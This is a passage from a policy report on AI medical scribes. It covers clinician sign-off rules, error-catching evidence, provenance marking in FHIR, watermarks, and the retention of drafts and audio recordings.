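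A doctor who signs a note written by a human scribe "affirms the note adequately documents the care provided". This is a claim about the note's content, but "adequately" is a loose standard, and the passage does not explicitly require the doctor to read the note. The manual is more explicit about rubber stamps, which it allows for doctors whose disability prevents them from signing. A doctor who uses a stamp certifies that they have reviewed the document.

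The strongest wording is in an optional statement that a doctor can send when a signature is missing or illegible. The doctor attests that the information is "true, accurate and complete to the best of my knowledge" and accepts that falsifying it could bring civil or criminal liability. But the statement refers to "notations that I made", which hardly describes sentences that software composed.

According to CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), a doctor who relies on a medical student's account of an office visit must review and verify it, whereas a doctor who uses a scribe only has to sign the entry. The difference makes sense if a scribe merely writes down what happens. CGS Medicare's *Non-Physicians Acting as Scribes for Physicians* (2012) describes a human scribe as a "living recorder" of the physician's words and actions.

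An AI scribe fits that description poorly, since it cannot see the doctor's actions and selects what to include. CMS nevertheless grouped it with transcription when it updated the fact sheet in July 2025. LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* reports that clinicians must now sign records transcribed by someone else or by AI to authenticate them. The rule for students would suit AI scribes better, because students and AI scribes can both add things the doctor never said or did.

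Only the clinician can attest to a note drafted by an AI scribe, whereas a human scribe can also attest to a note they drafted. Under one hospital's policy, *Use of Medical Scribes*, the scribe attests to the finished note first. The clinician then reviews it for accuracy, corrects it and adds a second attestation.

These rules are also weaker than they look. In ICD10monitor's *The Case of the Missing Signature*, the health lawyer David Glaser argues that Medicare manuals are not binding and that he knows of no statute or regulation that makes a signature a condition of payment. He was discussing earlier versions of the manuals, but the current manual still tells auditors to disregard a missing signature if no law or coverage policy requires one and they don't need it to establish who wrote the record.

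Hospital compliance offices may take a signature to mean more than Medicare does. UTHealth Houston's *Ambient Documentation* treats a signed note as the clinician's attestation that it is accurate and complete. Its example of misuse is a clinician who signs several AI notes without reading them, including some that record examinations that never took place.

### Texas, England and New South Wales

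Texas passed a law on reviewing AI-created records in 2025, but legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Kolkhorst's original *S.B. No. 1188* applied to AI used "for diagnostic or other purposes", which would have covered AI scribes. The bill required clinicians to ensure that the AI's information was accurate before entering it in a patient's record.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in the version that took effect on September 1, 2025, covers AI used for diagnostic purposes. It requires the clinician to review all records created with AI in a manner consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards. Its section on AI no longer mentions accuracy or a check before entry, although a bill analysis prepared for the Legislature still gives accuracy as the purpose of the review. The law probably covers an AI scribe that suggests a diagnosis, but may not cover one that only summarizes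 the conversation.

The standards in the Texas Medical Board's *Medical Records* predate the law and do not mention AI, but they require clinicians to ensure that any pre-populated examination fields contain "current and accurate" information. That requirement would fit the invented wrist examination if a regulator treated the scribe's draft as a pre-populated field. Under the new law, the state can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one, and a licensing agency can discipline anyone who breaks it three or more times.

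England relies on guidance for AI scribes, which NHS England first issued in April 2025, as HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reported. The current version, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, tells organizations to make sure users "review and approve" what the product writes before anyone acts on it.

NHS England's companion document for clinicians, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, is more demanding and makes the user accountable for the accuracy of what enters the record. The user must check the notes every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct any mistakes before filing the notes. If the scribe has translated a consultation, someone who understands the language may need to check the translation. Such a check might have caught the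 false denial of black stools.

NHS England also suggests ending a letter with a line stating that a professional has reviewed the letter and takes responsibility for it. That statement covers the first two meanings of a signature but not the third.

HPCA, the authority that supports health regulators in New South Wales, Australia, takes a similar position in *Why AI scribes still need human oversight*. It says clinicians must check the transcript for accuracy and completeness every time, however reliable the scribe has been, and tells them, "You, and only you, are responsible for your records."

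Under the English and Australian guidance, clinicians should read every note and correct it. Neither country's guidance sets a minimum reading time or calls for proof that the clinician read the note.

### Ontario's missing sign-off

OntarioMD, which helped Ontario choose its AI scribes, advised doctors to check AI notes by hand. But the province's Auditor General found that doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had done so. She recommended (Recommendation 6) that Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, adopt the best practices of other jurisdictions and require vendors to add a control that makes users attest that they have reviewed the notes.

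Supply Ontario agreed with the recommendation but promised only to work with vendors to determine the "feasibility" of mandatory confirmation in future purchases, which leaves out the 20 vendors it had already approved. Health care providers may also buy scribes that are not on the approved list, so a purchasing rule would not cover every scribe in use. The auditor's office checks progress on its recommendations after two and five years, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), so its first follow-up should come in about 2028.

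Doctors already sign notes electronically, so adding a confirmation button would probably not be difficult. Making sure that the person who presses it has read the note is harder.

### How well clinicians catch errors

The amount of editing is a poor measure of how well a clinician reviewed an AI draft. Clinicians in the California pilot typically changed about 9 percent of the words, but a doctor can rewrite a clumsy paragraph and still overlook a description of an examination that never took place. The physicians in that pilot also reported only the errors they noticed, so their reports don't show how many they missed.

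In a 2018 study of 217 speech-recognition notes by Zhou and colleagues, the share of notes with significant errors fell steeply after review, to 7.8 percent. But professional transcriptionists had corrected the notes before the doctors saw them. Errors per 100 words fell from 7.4 to 0.4 after the transcriptionists' work and only to 0.3 after the doctors'. Because the transcriptionists had left the doctors little to fix, the study does not show how well doctors would do alone. It therefore gives little support to the idea that a doctor's review is enough, especially since newer AI scribes work without the outside worker who used to check the drafts.

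In a more direct test in 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to answer simulated patient messages using AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty replies unedited. Doctors might catch more errors in notes about their own patients, because they remember the visit, but they might catch fewer at the end of a full day than in an experiment.

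Fox and colleagues describe a scribe vendor's study that compared two ways of finding errors in AI notes from 385 consultations in five countries. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2 percent of the notes, while an automated reviewer flagged 24.4 percent. Some of the automated flags may have been false alarms or trivial, so the clinicians did not necessarily miss three-quarters of the errors. But in the census, clinicians accepted nearly every suspected error they were shown, so it may be much easier for them to recognize an error that is pointed out than to spot one themselves in fluent text.

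### Why plausible errors and omissions get through

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output more than it deserves. In the *Lancet* essay *Clinician as editor*, Altschuler, Huntington and colleagues (2024) warn that drafts that already look complete will be hard to resist. A half-finished note prompts the doctor to think about what comes next, but a note with every heading filled in does not. Because most of its lines are correct, the doctor also gets used to agreeing with it. Reading "No swelling in the wrists" may even give the doctor a vague memory of having looked.

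Review also takes time. At about 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a 700-word draft takes about three minutes to read, or about an hour over 20 visits. If a thorough review took one minute longer per note than doctors now spend, it would add 20 minutes over 20 visits, more than the 16 minutes that scribes saved per eight hours of patient care. Altschuler and colleagues accept that careful editing may reduce the time saved. They want health care organizations to train clinicians as editors and to count editing as part of clinical work.

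Omissions are harder to catch than additions. A doctor can catch an invented wrist examination by noticing the line and comparing it with memory, but will notice that the draft leaves out a patient's remark about stopping folic acid only by recalling the remark unprompted. The drafts with the most omissions may also be the most pleasant to review, because they are short.

AI reviewers also seem to be worse at finding missing statements than invented ones. Fox and colleagues cite research in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2 percent of the statements in AI-written hospital summaries, but their own companion paper on omissions is titled *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. A second AI could therefore help doctors, but mostly with finding invented statements.

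### How many errors would remain

Suppose that 31.3 percent of drafts contain an important error, as in Fox and colleagues' census, and that review fixes 80 percent of those drafts. The 80 percent is an illustrative assumption. A doctor with 20 visits a day would receive about six faulty drafts and fix five of them. About 6 percent of the signed notes would still contain an important error, or slightly more than one a day.

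The result depends heavily on the assumption.

| Faulty drafts that review fixes | Signed notes still faulty | Faulty notes at 20 visits a day |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.6% | About one every three days |
| 80% | 6.3% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 15.7% | 3.1 |
| 33% | 21.0% | 4.2 |

The last row roughly matches the share of planted errors that physicians caught in the message experiment. The starting rate is also uncertain. The census's lower figure is 24.8 percent, which leaves out invented identities and dates. With that figure, an 80 percent success rate would leave about one faulty note a day.

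Some drafts contain more than one error, which makes the doctor less likely to catch them all. If a draft has two errors and the doctor has an independent 80 percent chance of catching each, the doctor will catch both only 64 percent of the time.

Even a small error rate can also produce many faulty notes across a health system. A Canadian program that pays for AI scribes in primary care supports about 1.2 million visits a month, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. If 6.3 percent of the notes from those visits still contained an error, about 75,000 faulty notes would enter patients' records each month.

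Better AI scribes would not necessarily reduce the share of faulty signed notes in proportion, because doctors may read less carefully as errors become rarer. If the share of faulty drafts fell from 31.3 to 10 percent, but doctors came to trust the scribe and fixed only 40 percent of those drafts instead of 80, the share of signed notes that are faulty would only fall from about 6.3 to 6 percent.

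### Ways to design the sign-off

In the simplest design, the doctor signs the whole note with one click. This identifies who is responsible and takes almost no time, but it doesn't prove that the doctor read anything. A sentence such as "I have reviewed this note" adds little if the software inserts it automatically, because it would appear whether or not it was true, like the consent line in the Sharp lawsuit.

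In a second design, the doctor confirms the riskiest parts of the note separately, such as allergies, medicines and the physical examination. If the software displays "No swelling in the wrists" with a box to tick, a hurried doctor will probably tick it. If doctors instead have to list the parts of the body they examined before seeing the draft, they must answer from memory. Software could also leave the examination section empty for telephone visits, which would prevent one type of fabrication without relying on anyone's attention.

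Separate confirmation would cover only part of the problem. The census groups for allergies and medicines and for examinations after remote consultations contain 153 of the 618 findings, about a quarter, counting repeat detections. Suppose a quarter of faulty drafts have their error in these areas, and separate confirmation leads doctors to fix 95 percent of those errors instead of 80 percent. The share of signed notes with an error would fall only from 6.3 to 5.1 percent. That could still be worthwhile, because a false allergy can be much more dangerous than a wrong date.

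Which items clinicians should have to confirm is debatable. Island Health, a health authority in British Columbia, gives its clinicians a short checklist for text from AI scribes. It covers the right patient and visit, dates and pronouns, which would help catch the invented names and dates in the census, but it does not single out medicines or the examination. A longer list would cover more, but clinicians might pay less attention to it. Doctors already override most of the drug-safety warnings in their EHRs, and they could similarly tick a dozen confirmation boxes per note without checking each item.

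The third design, sampled audits, measures how well doctors review notes instead of having them vouch for their own review. An auditor compares some signed notes with recordings of the visits and counts the remaining errors. NHS England already tells organizations to audit notes continually and to collect their own monitoring data rather than rely on the manufacturer's.

An audit has to sample enough notes to be likely to find errors. If 6.3 percent of a doctor's notes contain an error, an audit of ten notes has about a 52 percent chance of finding none, even if the auditor catches every error in the sample. With 50 notes, the chance is about 4 percent. An audit cannot correct the notes it does not sample, but a clinic can use it to learn which doctors need more time and which products produce the most errors.

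A clinic could also plant errors in a few drafts, as airport security agencies add images of fake weapons to luggage scans to test their screeners. Before a note entered the record, the software would have to remove any planted error the doctor missed. The test would give a direct estimate of the 80 percent figure, though planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

These designs work best together. A click establishes who is responsible for the note, targeted questions direct the clinician's attention to high-risk lines, and audits measure the errors that still get through.

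### Who should take the blame

The main objection to attestation is that it moves blame to clinicians without making notes more accurate. If a vendor sells an error-prone scribe and a hospital schedules 20 visits a day with no time for review, the doctor who clicks "I have reviewed this note" is still blamed for the mistakes. The click might even make the record worse by giving later readers more confidence in a note that nobody read.

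British doctors raised a related complaint about guidance from the country's medicines regulator. The Ontario auditor had praised NHS England for telling health organizations to use only scribes registered as medical devices. But according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, the regulator's newer guidance confirms that products are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Critics argue that this leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

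The argument for requiring a signature is that someone has to answer for the note. A patient with a false diagnosis needs a person who can correct it, and a court needs a witness it can question, neither of which software can be. The doctor is usually the only professional who was in the room, and doctors were responsible for their notes long before AI scribes existed. If no one had to sign, clinics would have even less reason to make sure anyone read the drafts.

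This is a good argument for keeping the signature, but it does not show that signatures reduce errors. The emergency physicians whom Berdahl and colleagues studied were fully responsible for their notes, and observers still could not confirm nearly half of the examinations they documented. Making people responsible for errors helps most when they have the time and information to prevent them.

Others can share responsibility with the doctor. NHS England warns health organizations that they may still be liable for claims arising from AI products, and advises them to set out the supplier's responsibilities in the contract. Vendors are better placed than any single doctor to know how often their products record examinations that never happened, and could be required to disclose this. Clinics control doctors' schedules, so a clinic that leaves its doctors no time to read their notes has helped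 cause the errors they sign.

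## Provenance marking: recording who or what wrote each sentence

A clinician's signature covers every sentence in a note, whether the clinician typed it, a template inserted it or an AI scribe composed it. Provenance marking would record who or what produced each passage, from what source and when, so that later readers could tell the three kinds of text apart.

### "Lungs clear" at three levels

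Suppose the arthritis patient returns three months later with a dry cough. Methotrexate occasionally inflames the lungs, so a new doctor wants to know how her chest sounded at the last visit. The old note reads "Lungs clear."

| Level of marking | What the new doctor would see | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the whole note | "Drafted with AI" | Whether the scribe, a template or the first doctor supplied "Lungs clear" |
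| Tag on each passage | "Lungs clear" marked as the scribe's text, unedited | Whether anyone listened to her chest |
| Link to the transcript | The words behind the statement, and who spoke them | Whether those words were true, and what happened in silence |

The link is the most informative. If it leads to the first doctor's remark "Your lungs sound clear," the finding comes from a doctor who listened to the patient's lungs. If it leads to the patient's remark "My breathing's been fine," the scribe has presented her report as an examination finding. A scribe did the same with the rash in Fox and colleagues' telephone consultation.

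The tag becomes important when nothing in the transcript supports a statement. If the doctor typed a finding, it may come from a silent examination, but a finding drafted by the scribe is much more suspicious because the scribe had nothing in the conversation to base it on.

### Audit trails, stored drafts and shaded text

An EHR's audit trail may not show where each sentence came from. If an AI scribe files its draft through the doctor's account, the log may show the doctor adding 700 words at once. Idem Labs, a company that reconstructs AI's role in medical records for lawyers, says most American hospitals cannot tell which model wrote which sentence of a signed note. The company profits from this problem and gives no hospital count to support its claim.

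A hospital could recover much of a note's provenance by storing the AI draft and comparing it with the signed note. Sentences that appear in both came from the AI scribe, while new ones came from the doctor, a template or another note. At least one vendor already keeps enough data for this, since it supplied editing data for 960 notes in the California pilot.

To distinguish typed text from templated or pasted text, the hospital would also need the EHR's records of how text entered the note. An EHR can use the same information to shade copied or imported text on screen. In 2016, a patient safety partnership convened by the nonprofit ECRI recommended that EHRs make copied text easy to identify.

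Shading works best when it is rare. In the study at the University of California, San Francisco, clinicians had typed only 18 percent of a typical note, so shading the rest would color more than four-fifths of the page. Highlighting only the examination findings that nobody typed or said aloud might better help a doctor find what to check.

Some vendors already link notes to transcripts. Abridge's Linked Evidence lets a clinician select part of a draft and see the related part of the conversation. This mainly helps the doctor who signs the note, because the link stops working once the hospital deletes the transcript. A vendor could address this by saving the few supporting words alongside each statement. But software also chooses the links, and it could link an invented finding to an unrelated remark. A doctor who sees the link but doesn't open it may then trust the finding more than if there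 were no link.

### Marking AI-generated data in FHIR

Marks can move between hospitals only if different companies' software reads them the same way. HL7, an international standards organization, publishes FHIR, a format for exchanging health data. FHIR divides a record into units called resources, such as a test result, a care plan or a document. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide that was still a working draft in November 2026, describes two ways to show that AI helped produce a resource.

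The simpler way is to put a label inside the resource, using the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"). The draft requires this label on every resource that AI has influenced in any way, even if AI produced only one element of it. Software can also label the specific element. The code does not show how much AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result.

The more detailed way is to use a separate resource called Provenance. If the EHR stored "Lungs clear" as an individual finding, its Provenance could contain the following.

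| Part of the Provenance resource | Entry for "Lungs clear" |
|---|---|
| Target | The chest finding |
| Time | When the scribe drafted it |
| Author | The scribe's name and version |
| Verifier | The doctor who reviewed it |
| Inputs | The transcript and the instructions given to the model |

Records this detailed would help most after someone discovers a fault. If a vendor learned that one version of its scribe invents chest findings, a hospital could search for the notes that version drafted and review those first. Without a record of the version, staff might have to review every note from the period.

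HL7 requires the label but not a Provenance resource, so a missing Provenance resource does not mean that a person wrote the text. HL7's earlier draft made the label optional and warned that tags "may have adverse effects" in some uses. In Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026), John Moehrke, who co-chairs HL7's security working group, argued for requiring the label because without it, software has to keep looking for Provenance to find out whether AI was involved.

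Malte Sussdorff, a developer at cognovis, has tried the guide in two German practices with about ten doctors. His software transcribes speech, removes identifying details, has a language model suggest entries for the record, and saves them with Provenance after a doctor approves them. He is also building a display in which an "AI assisted" button beside each affected field opens the details. Sussdorff said connecting the guide to the product took about an hour with an AI agent, followed by a day of implementation. His experience suggests that the programming need not be a large obstacle, at least for a small system that already stores information in separate fields.

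Ordinary notes are harder to mark because they are often a single block of text. To tag only "Lungs clear", software would have to store it separately or record its exact position in the note. In the same discussion, Sam Schifman, a software engineer at Red Hat, recommended putting links to the exact source words in the Provenance resource so that they do not bloat the clinical data.

When AI tools are chained, one model may transcribe a word wrongly and the next may use it in a plausible sentence. Gino Canessa, a software engineer at Microsoft, said each step would need its own Provenance, but Moehrke acknowledged that the guide does not yet cover such chains. Sussdorff saves the transcript separately, with its own label and Provenance, before the next model uses it, so an investigator could see whether an error was already in the transcript.

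### What American rules require

Federal rules do not require electronic health records (EHRs) to show which sentences AI wrote. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology runs a voluntary program to certify EHR software, and hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built it, what data it was trained on and how well it performs.

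That requirement ends on December 28, 2026, under the HTI-5 final rule. ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" during care and that the cost discouraged investment. Some commenters replied that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose software and monitor its safety. Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. But a model card describes a tool, so it would not have shown whether the tool wrote a particular sentence.

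Audit trails have fared better. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed the audit-log criteria for removal, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule kept the program's privacy and security requirements. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) reports that small and rural providers had worried most about losing these requirements because such providers have the least power to demand these features from vendors.

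ONC also maintains a standard set of health data for exchange, which includes some provenance. Commenting on the planned fifth version, the Medicare agency CMS noted that the set recorded the time and the author's organization but not the author. CMS asked ONC to add the author so that doctors receiving a note would know who wrote it. ONC's definitions now include the author's role and allow the author to be a device, so an AI scribe could in principle be listed as the author. The definitions do not call for an author for each sentence.

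State disclosure laws mostly concern what patients are told. California's Assembly Bill 3030 requires a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, but exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. Texas's S.B. 1188 requires clinicians who use AI for diagnostic purposes to tell their patients. A doctor could comply with both laws and still send a colleague a note that doesn't show which lines the software drafted.

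### How marks get lost

If the new doctor copies "Lungs clear" into a referral letter, the tag may be lost. Printing and faxing also lose the tag unless the software converts it into a visible mark. The surgeon who receives the letter cannot tell whether a person wrote an unmarked sentence or the sentence lost its tag on the way, so it is safest to treat its origin as unknown.

Exporting the note can also make its provenance less precise. American hospitals still exchange many records in an older HL7 format called C-CDA, and Pennic reports that HTI-5 extended its use for several years. HL7's *Consolidated CDA (C-CDA)* allows provenance for an entry, a section or a whole document. If the sending hospital records provenance only for the physical examination section as a whole, the receiving hospital cannot tell a finding the doctor typed from one the scribe drafted. HL7's AI guide covers only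 FHIR data, so software that converts a note to the older format would need another way to carry the label.

When a doctor edits a draft, the source of the words may differ from the source of the claim. Suppose the AI scribe writes "Lungs clear" and the doctor, who heard crackles, changes it to "Lungs not clear." Two of the three words came from the scribe, but the finding is the doctor's. Another doctor might reword an invented "Lungs clear" as "Chest normal" for style. A comparison of the two texts would attribute that sentence to the doctor, although the scribe supplied the false finding. To handle both cases, software would have to track where each claim came from as well as who chose the words.

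Even if a label is preserved, it can become uninformative when it appears on nearly every note. Suppose that 6 percent of AI-drafted notes contain an important error after review, compared with 4 percent of other notes. If AI drafts 10 percent of notes, the overall error rate is 4.2 percent, and seeing the label raises a reader's estimate from 4.2 to 6 percent. If AI drafts 90 percent, the label raises the estimate only from 5.8 to 6 percent. HL7's broad definition makes near-universal labeling more likely, because a resource gets the same label whether AI wrote all of it or a single element.

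### Watermarks in the words themselves

A statistical watermark avoids some of these losses because it is part of the wording and would survive copying, printing and faxing. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the possible next words into two groups, green and red, and nudges the model toward green words. A person writing without the key would choose green words about half the time if the groups are equal, so an unusually high share suggests that the model wrote the text.

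The method needs enough text to rule out coincidence. A 200-word draft with 140 green words has 40 more than the 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1 words, so the count is 5.7 standard deviations above the average. A person would write that many green words by chance less than once in ten million tries.

If a doctor then replaces half of the words, about 120 of the 200 will be green. About one in 350 human-written notes would also reach that total, so a detector set to flag it would wrongly flag roughly 3,000 in a million. The real signal would probably be even weaker, because changing one word also changes the groups for the next.

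A single sentence is too short for a watermark to show who wrote it. All five words of "Lungs clear to auscultation bilaterally" would be green by chance once in 32 times. In a human-written note with 40 sentences of that length, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one would look fully watermarked. Standard medical phrases also leave the model few sensible alternatives, so it often cannot choose a green word without writing something odd. A watermark could still help developers estimate how much of a large archive is AI-drafted.

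### Origin, truth and readers' trust

Even a perfect tag would show only where a sentence came from, not whether it is accurate. An AI scribe can correctly record that a doctor heard clear lungs. Doctors can also insert a normal chest examination that never happened, so a reader who treated "written by a person" as a guarantee would have trusted every unconfirmed examination in the emergency department notes that Berdahl and colleagues studied.

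A tag that marks text as verified by a clinician needs similar caution. HL7's earlier draft suggested that readers might need to scrutinize an AI result less if a person had checked it. That is reasonable if the check was careful. But if the software adds the tag whenever a doctor signs, the tag is no better evidence of careful reading than the signature.

There is some evidence that AI labels reduce trust regardless of accuracy. In two experiments published in 2024, Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 2,280 people medical advice and varied only its stated source, which was a doctor, an AI system or a doctor using AI. People rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI was involved, even alongside a doctor. The participants were members of the public reading advice, so clinicians reading notes may react differently.

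A useful label would make clinicians doubt false statements more than true ones. No published study appears to have tested whether labels do this for AI-drafted notes. Links to the transcript seem more promising, because a suspicious reader can check the note against it, but they help only if busy clinicians open them.

### The dispute over drafts and logs

Marking a note in detail creates more records to store, and lawyers disagree about what to do with them. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* warns hospitals' lawyers that one AI scribe can produce audio, transcripts, summaries, drafts and system logs, each with its own privacy, retention and disclosure risks. The firm also advises hospitals to specify in vendor contracts who owns and controls the AI's output.

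Two lawyers at Epstein Becker Green recommend keeping most of this material out of the clinical note. Jim Flynn argues that extra AI material would "muddy" the account of the doctor's reasoning, and that keeping too much of it creates litigation risks. Alaap Shah would keep clinician-reviewed content in the medical record, apply a retention policy to drafts, and store logs and confidence scores in separate technical files.

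The concern about clutter is reasonable. A doctor treating a cough doesn't need three rejected versions of the patient's history. A confidence score could also mislead jurors, who might read a score of 62 percent as a 38 percent chance that the doctor was wrong, even if the vendor never tested whether its scores match real error rates.

Idem Labs wants the opposite emphasis, because nobody can reconstruct an AI error from records that no longer exist. Suppose the arthritis patient's lawyer accuses her doctor of inventing "No swelling in the wrists." A stored draft containing the same line would show that the software wrote it first. The doctor would still have to explain signing it, but overlooking a false sentence is very different from inventing one. Without the draft, the doctor may be unable to prove where the line came from.

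The draft can also hurt the defense. If it contained "Both wrists swollen" and the doctor changed this to "No swelling," the patient's lawyer could present the change as a cover-up. The doctor might have been correcting a finding the AI made up, and the jury would have to decide which explanation to believe.

The two sides disagree mostly about how much to keep before anyone complains, and for how long. Shah wants a separate repository to show that the hospital managed the risks of AI responsibly, which requires keeping some records. Drafts stored separately can still be used in court, since American courts generally let parties request relevant documents wherever a hospital keeps them. Once a hospital can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant files that its normal schedule would delete.

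A warning in the note is a poor substitute for those records. Midwest Medical Edition's *Virtual Scribing* calls it good practice to disclose that AI helped write a note, but advises against further disclaimers about possible errors. Such disclaimers offer no real protection and may increase liability, because they show that the clinic knew about the errors and did not fix them.

A hospital could store one AI draft per visit, the AI scribe's version number and a record of the doctor's edits outside the clinical note for a fixed period. It could discard alternative drafts and untested confidence scores sooner. This would preserve evidence of whether the AI or the doctor introduced a statement, without filling the chart with material that no treating doctor needs.

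## Keeping the audio: the case for and against

A stored AI draft can show whether the software or the doctor wrote a sentence in the note, but not whether anyone said it at the visit. Checking that requires the original audio, which many American hospitals never receive.

### What a recording can settle

Suppose the arthritis patient and her doctor disagree about several parts of one visit, and the clinic still has the full recording.

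| Disputed question | What the recording would show |
|---|---|
| How long did she say her stiffness lasted? | Her answer, in her own words |
| Did the doctor warn her about drinking while on methotrexate? | Whether the doctor said so during the visit |
| Did she agree to a steroid injection? | The doctor's explanation and her reply, but not how much she understood |
| Did the doctor examine her wrists? | Any remark about them, though silence fits either answer |
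| Why did the doctor leave her treatment unchanged? | Only the reasons the doctor spoke aloud |
| Had the doctor read the hospital's letter beforehand? | Nothing, unless somebody mentioned it |

Recordings are most useful in disputes about advice and consent, because both are usually spoken. In Fox and colleagues' census, one draft recorded a question about an earlier doctor's aspirin warning as a warning given at the current visit. A few seconds of audio would expose that mistake. Proving that a doctor never gave a warning is harder, because the doctor might have phoned the patient the next day.

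A clinician should ask for consent to record before starting the recorder, so the audio won't include the patient's answer unless the clinician asks again once it is running. The audio might therefore not have settled the dispute in the Sharp lawsuit even if it still existed.

The audio is also better evidence than the transcript. Nihal Haque's scribe wrote that a patient who had two drinks a week did not drink. If the transcript contained the same mistake, a reader might take it as confirmation of the note. Only someone who listened to the patient's answer could tell that both were wrong.

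### The case for keeping transcripts

In the *New England Journal of Medicine* article *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?*, Goodman and Morgan (2025) argue for keeping transcripts. They believe that most American institutions, and perhaps all, delete them, mainly because they fear malpractice suits. The clinician has the transcript while editing the note, but it is gone by the time a lawyer would normally file a case. Hospitals have not published their policies, so Goodman and Morgan base this account on conversations with colleagues and discussions in research and legal networks, not on a survey.

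Goodman and Morgan object that a hospital without transcripts cannot check how accurate its scribe is. As of December 2025, they had found no peer-reviewed studies of real visits that measured how often scribes fabricate content and whether clinicians notice. Some vendors keep de-identified recordings and transcripts to build new products, so they may have evidence about their scribes' accuracy that their customers have deleted.

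A transcript can also preserve clues that an accurate note leaves out. In Goodman and Morgan's invented example, a patient describes back pain "like fire across the side" that hurts to touch but does not get worse with movement. The AI draft records only musculoskeletal back pain and a plan for physical therapy. The patient's description might have suggested shingles without a rash. With many transcripts, researchers could study whether patients with rare cancers mention subtle symptoms years before diagnosis, or whether doctors who interrupt more often make more diagnostic errors.

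*The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* makes a related argument about fairness. A record in the patient's own words is harder for a doctor to ignore or play down, so the paper favors preserving those words securely, though it accepts that this conflicts with rules on limiting stored data.

Malpractice insurers see the same recordings as a danger. In *Always On*, Byrne (2025), a risk manager for the insurer ProAssurance, finds "scant justification" for keeping audio once the note is in the record. He warns that even a minor inconsistency between the recording and the note could make the whole record look unreliable, or suggest that the doctor did not read the draft. The concern is fair because every note leaves things out, and a lawyer with the recording could present each omission as carelessness.

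But recordings would also help many doctors. Suppose that 100 patients sue, each claiming that nobody warned them about a side effect. All 100 notes record a warning, but the doctor gave it in only 70 of the visits. If juries believe the note 80 percent of the time whether or not it is true, doctors win 80 cases without recordings, including 24 in which they gave no warning. With recordings, they win the 70 cases they should win. An insurer that looked only at the totals would prefer to delete the recordings, but 14 doctors who gave the warning would then lose their cases.

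### Ways to keep transcripts without the legal risk

Goodman and Morgan suggest that hospitals start by sharing their retention policies with each other, for example through anonymous surveys. They then propose three kinds of protection that would each solve part of the problem.

A hospital could permanently remove the details that link a transcript to a patient and a clinician. To study accuracy, it would have to pair each transcript with its signed note first, since it could not match them afterward. The details are also hard to remove. *The digital scribe* pointed out in 2018 that people mention relatives, carers and other doctors by name throughout a clinical conversation. Audio is even harder to de-identify because a voice can identify its owner, and HIPAA's standard list of identifiers to remove includes voice prints.

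Canadian regulators are skeptical of this approach. BLG (2026), a law firm that compared guidance from Ontario, British Columbia and Alberta, concludes that the nature of the data leaves very little room for lawful secondary use. It adds that developers are not allowed to train models on personal health information even if patients consent.

Hospitals could instead keep transcripts only for quality improvement, which Goodman and Morgan say may protect them from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other. But this protection could be weak. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, for example, protects analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organizations but not original patient records. A hospital's report on its AI scribe's error rate might stay confidential, but a patient's lawyer could still ask for the recording behind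 it.

Goodman and Morgan suggest new laws for transcripts that researchers can link to individual patients. These could create a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability or disclosure for hospitals that meet set conditions, or a "blackout" period during which malpractice lawyers could not obtain the transcripts. A hospital could then hold proof that a doctor gave no warning and lawfully withhold it from the injured patient. But if the hospital would otherwise have deleted the transcript, the patient is no worse off in court, and researchers can study it. Such a law would need to stop both sides from using the transcripts in court, or hospitals could produce the helpful ones and keep the damaging ones secret.

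### *Raphael v. Mantei*

One of the first American rulings on access to an AI scribe's recording went against the patient. In March 2026, Gail Renee Raphael had her last visit with her primary care doctor, a telehealth appointment with The Vancouver Clinic in Washington State, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* They discussed the doctor's unsuccessful attempts to find her a rheumatologist, and at the end the doctor told Raphael she was withdrawing as her physician. The clinic's AI scribe, DAX, recorded the conversation. Raphael asked the Clark County Superior Court for a preliminary injunction and access to the recording.

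Her claim depended on the state's medical records law, Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 70.02 RCW* (2023). It gives patients the right to examine and copy their recorded health care information, normally within 15 working days of a written request. This covers anything "oral or recorded in any form or medium" that identifies a patient and directly relates to the patient's care. But a provider can refuse access to information that it reasonably believes it compiled and uses "solely" for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administration.

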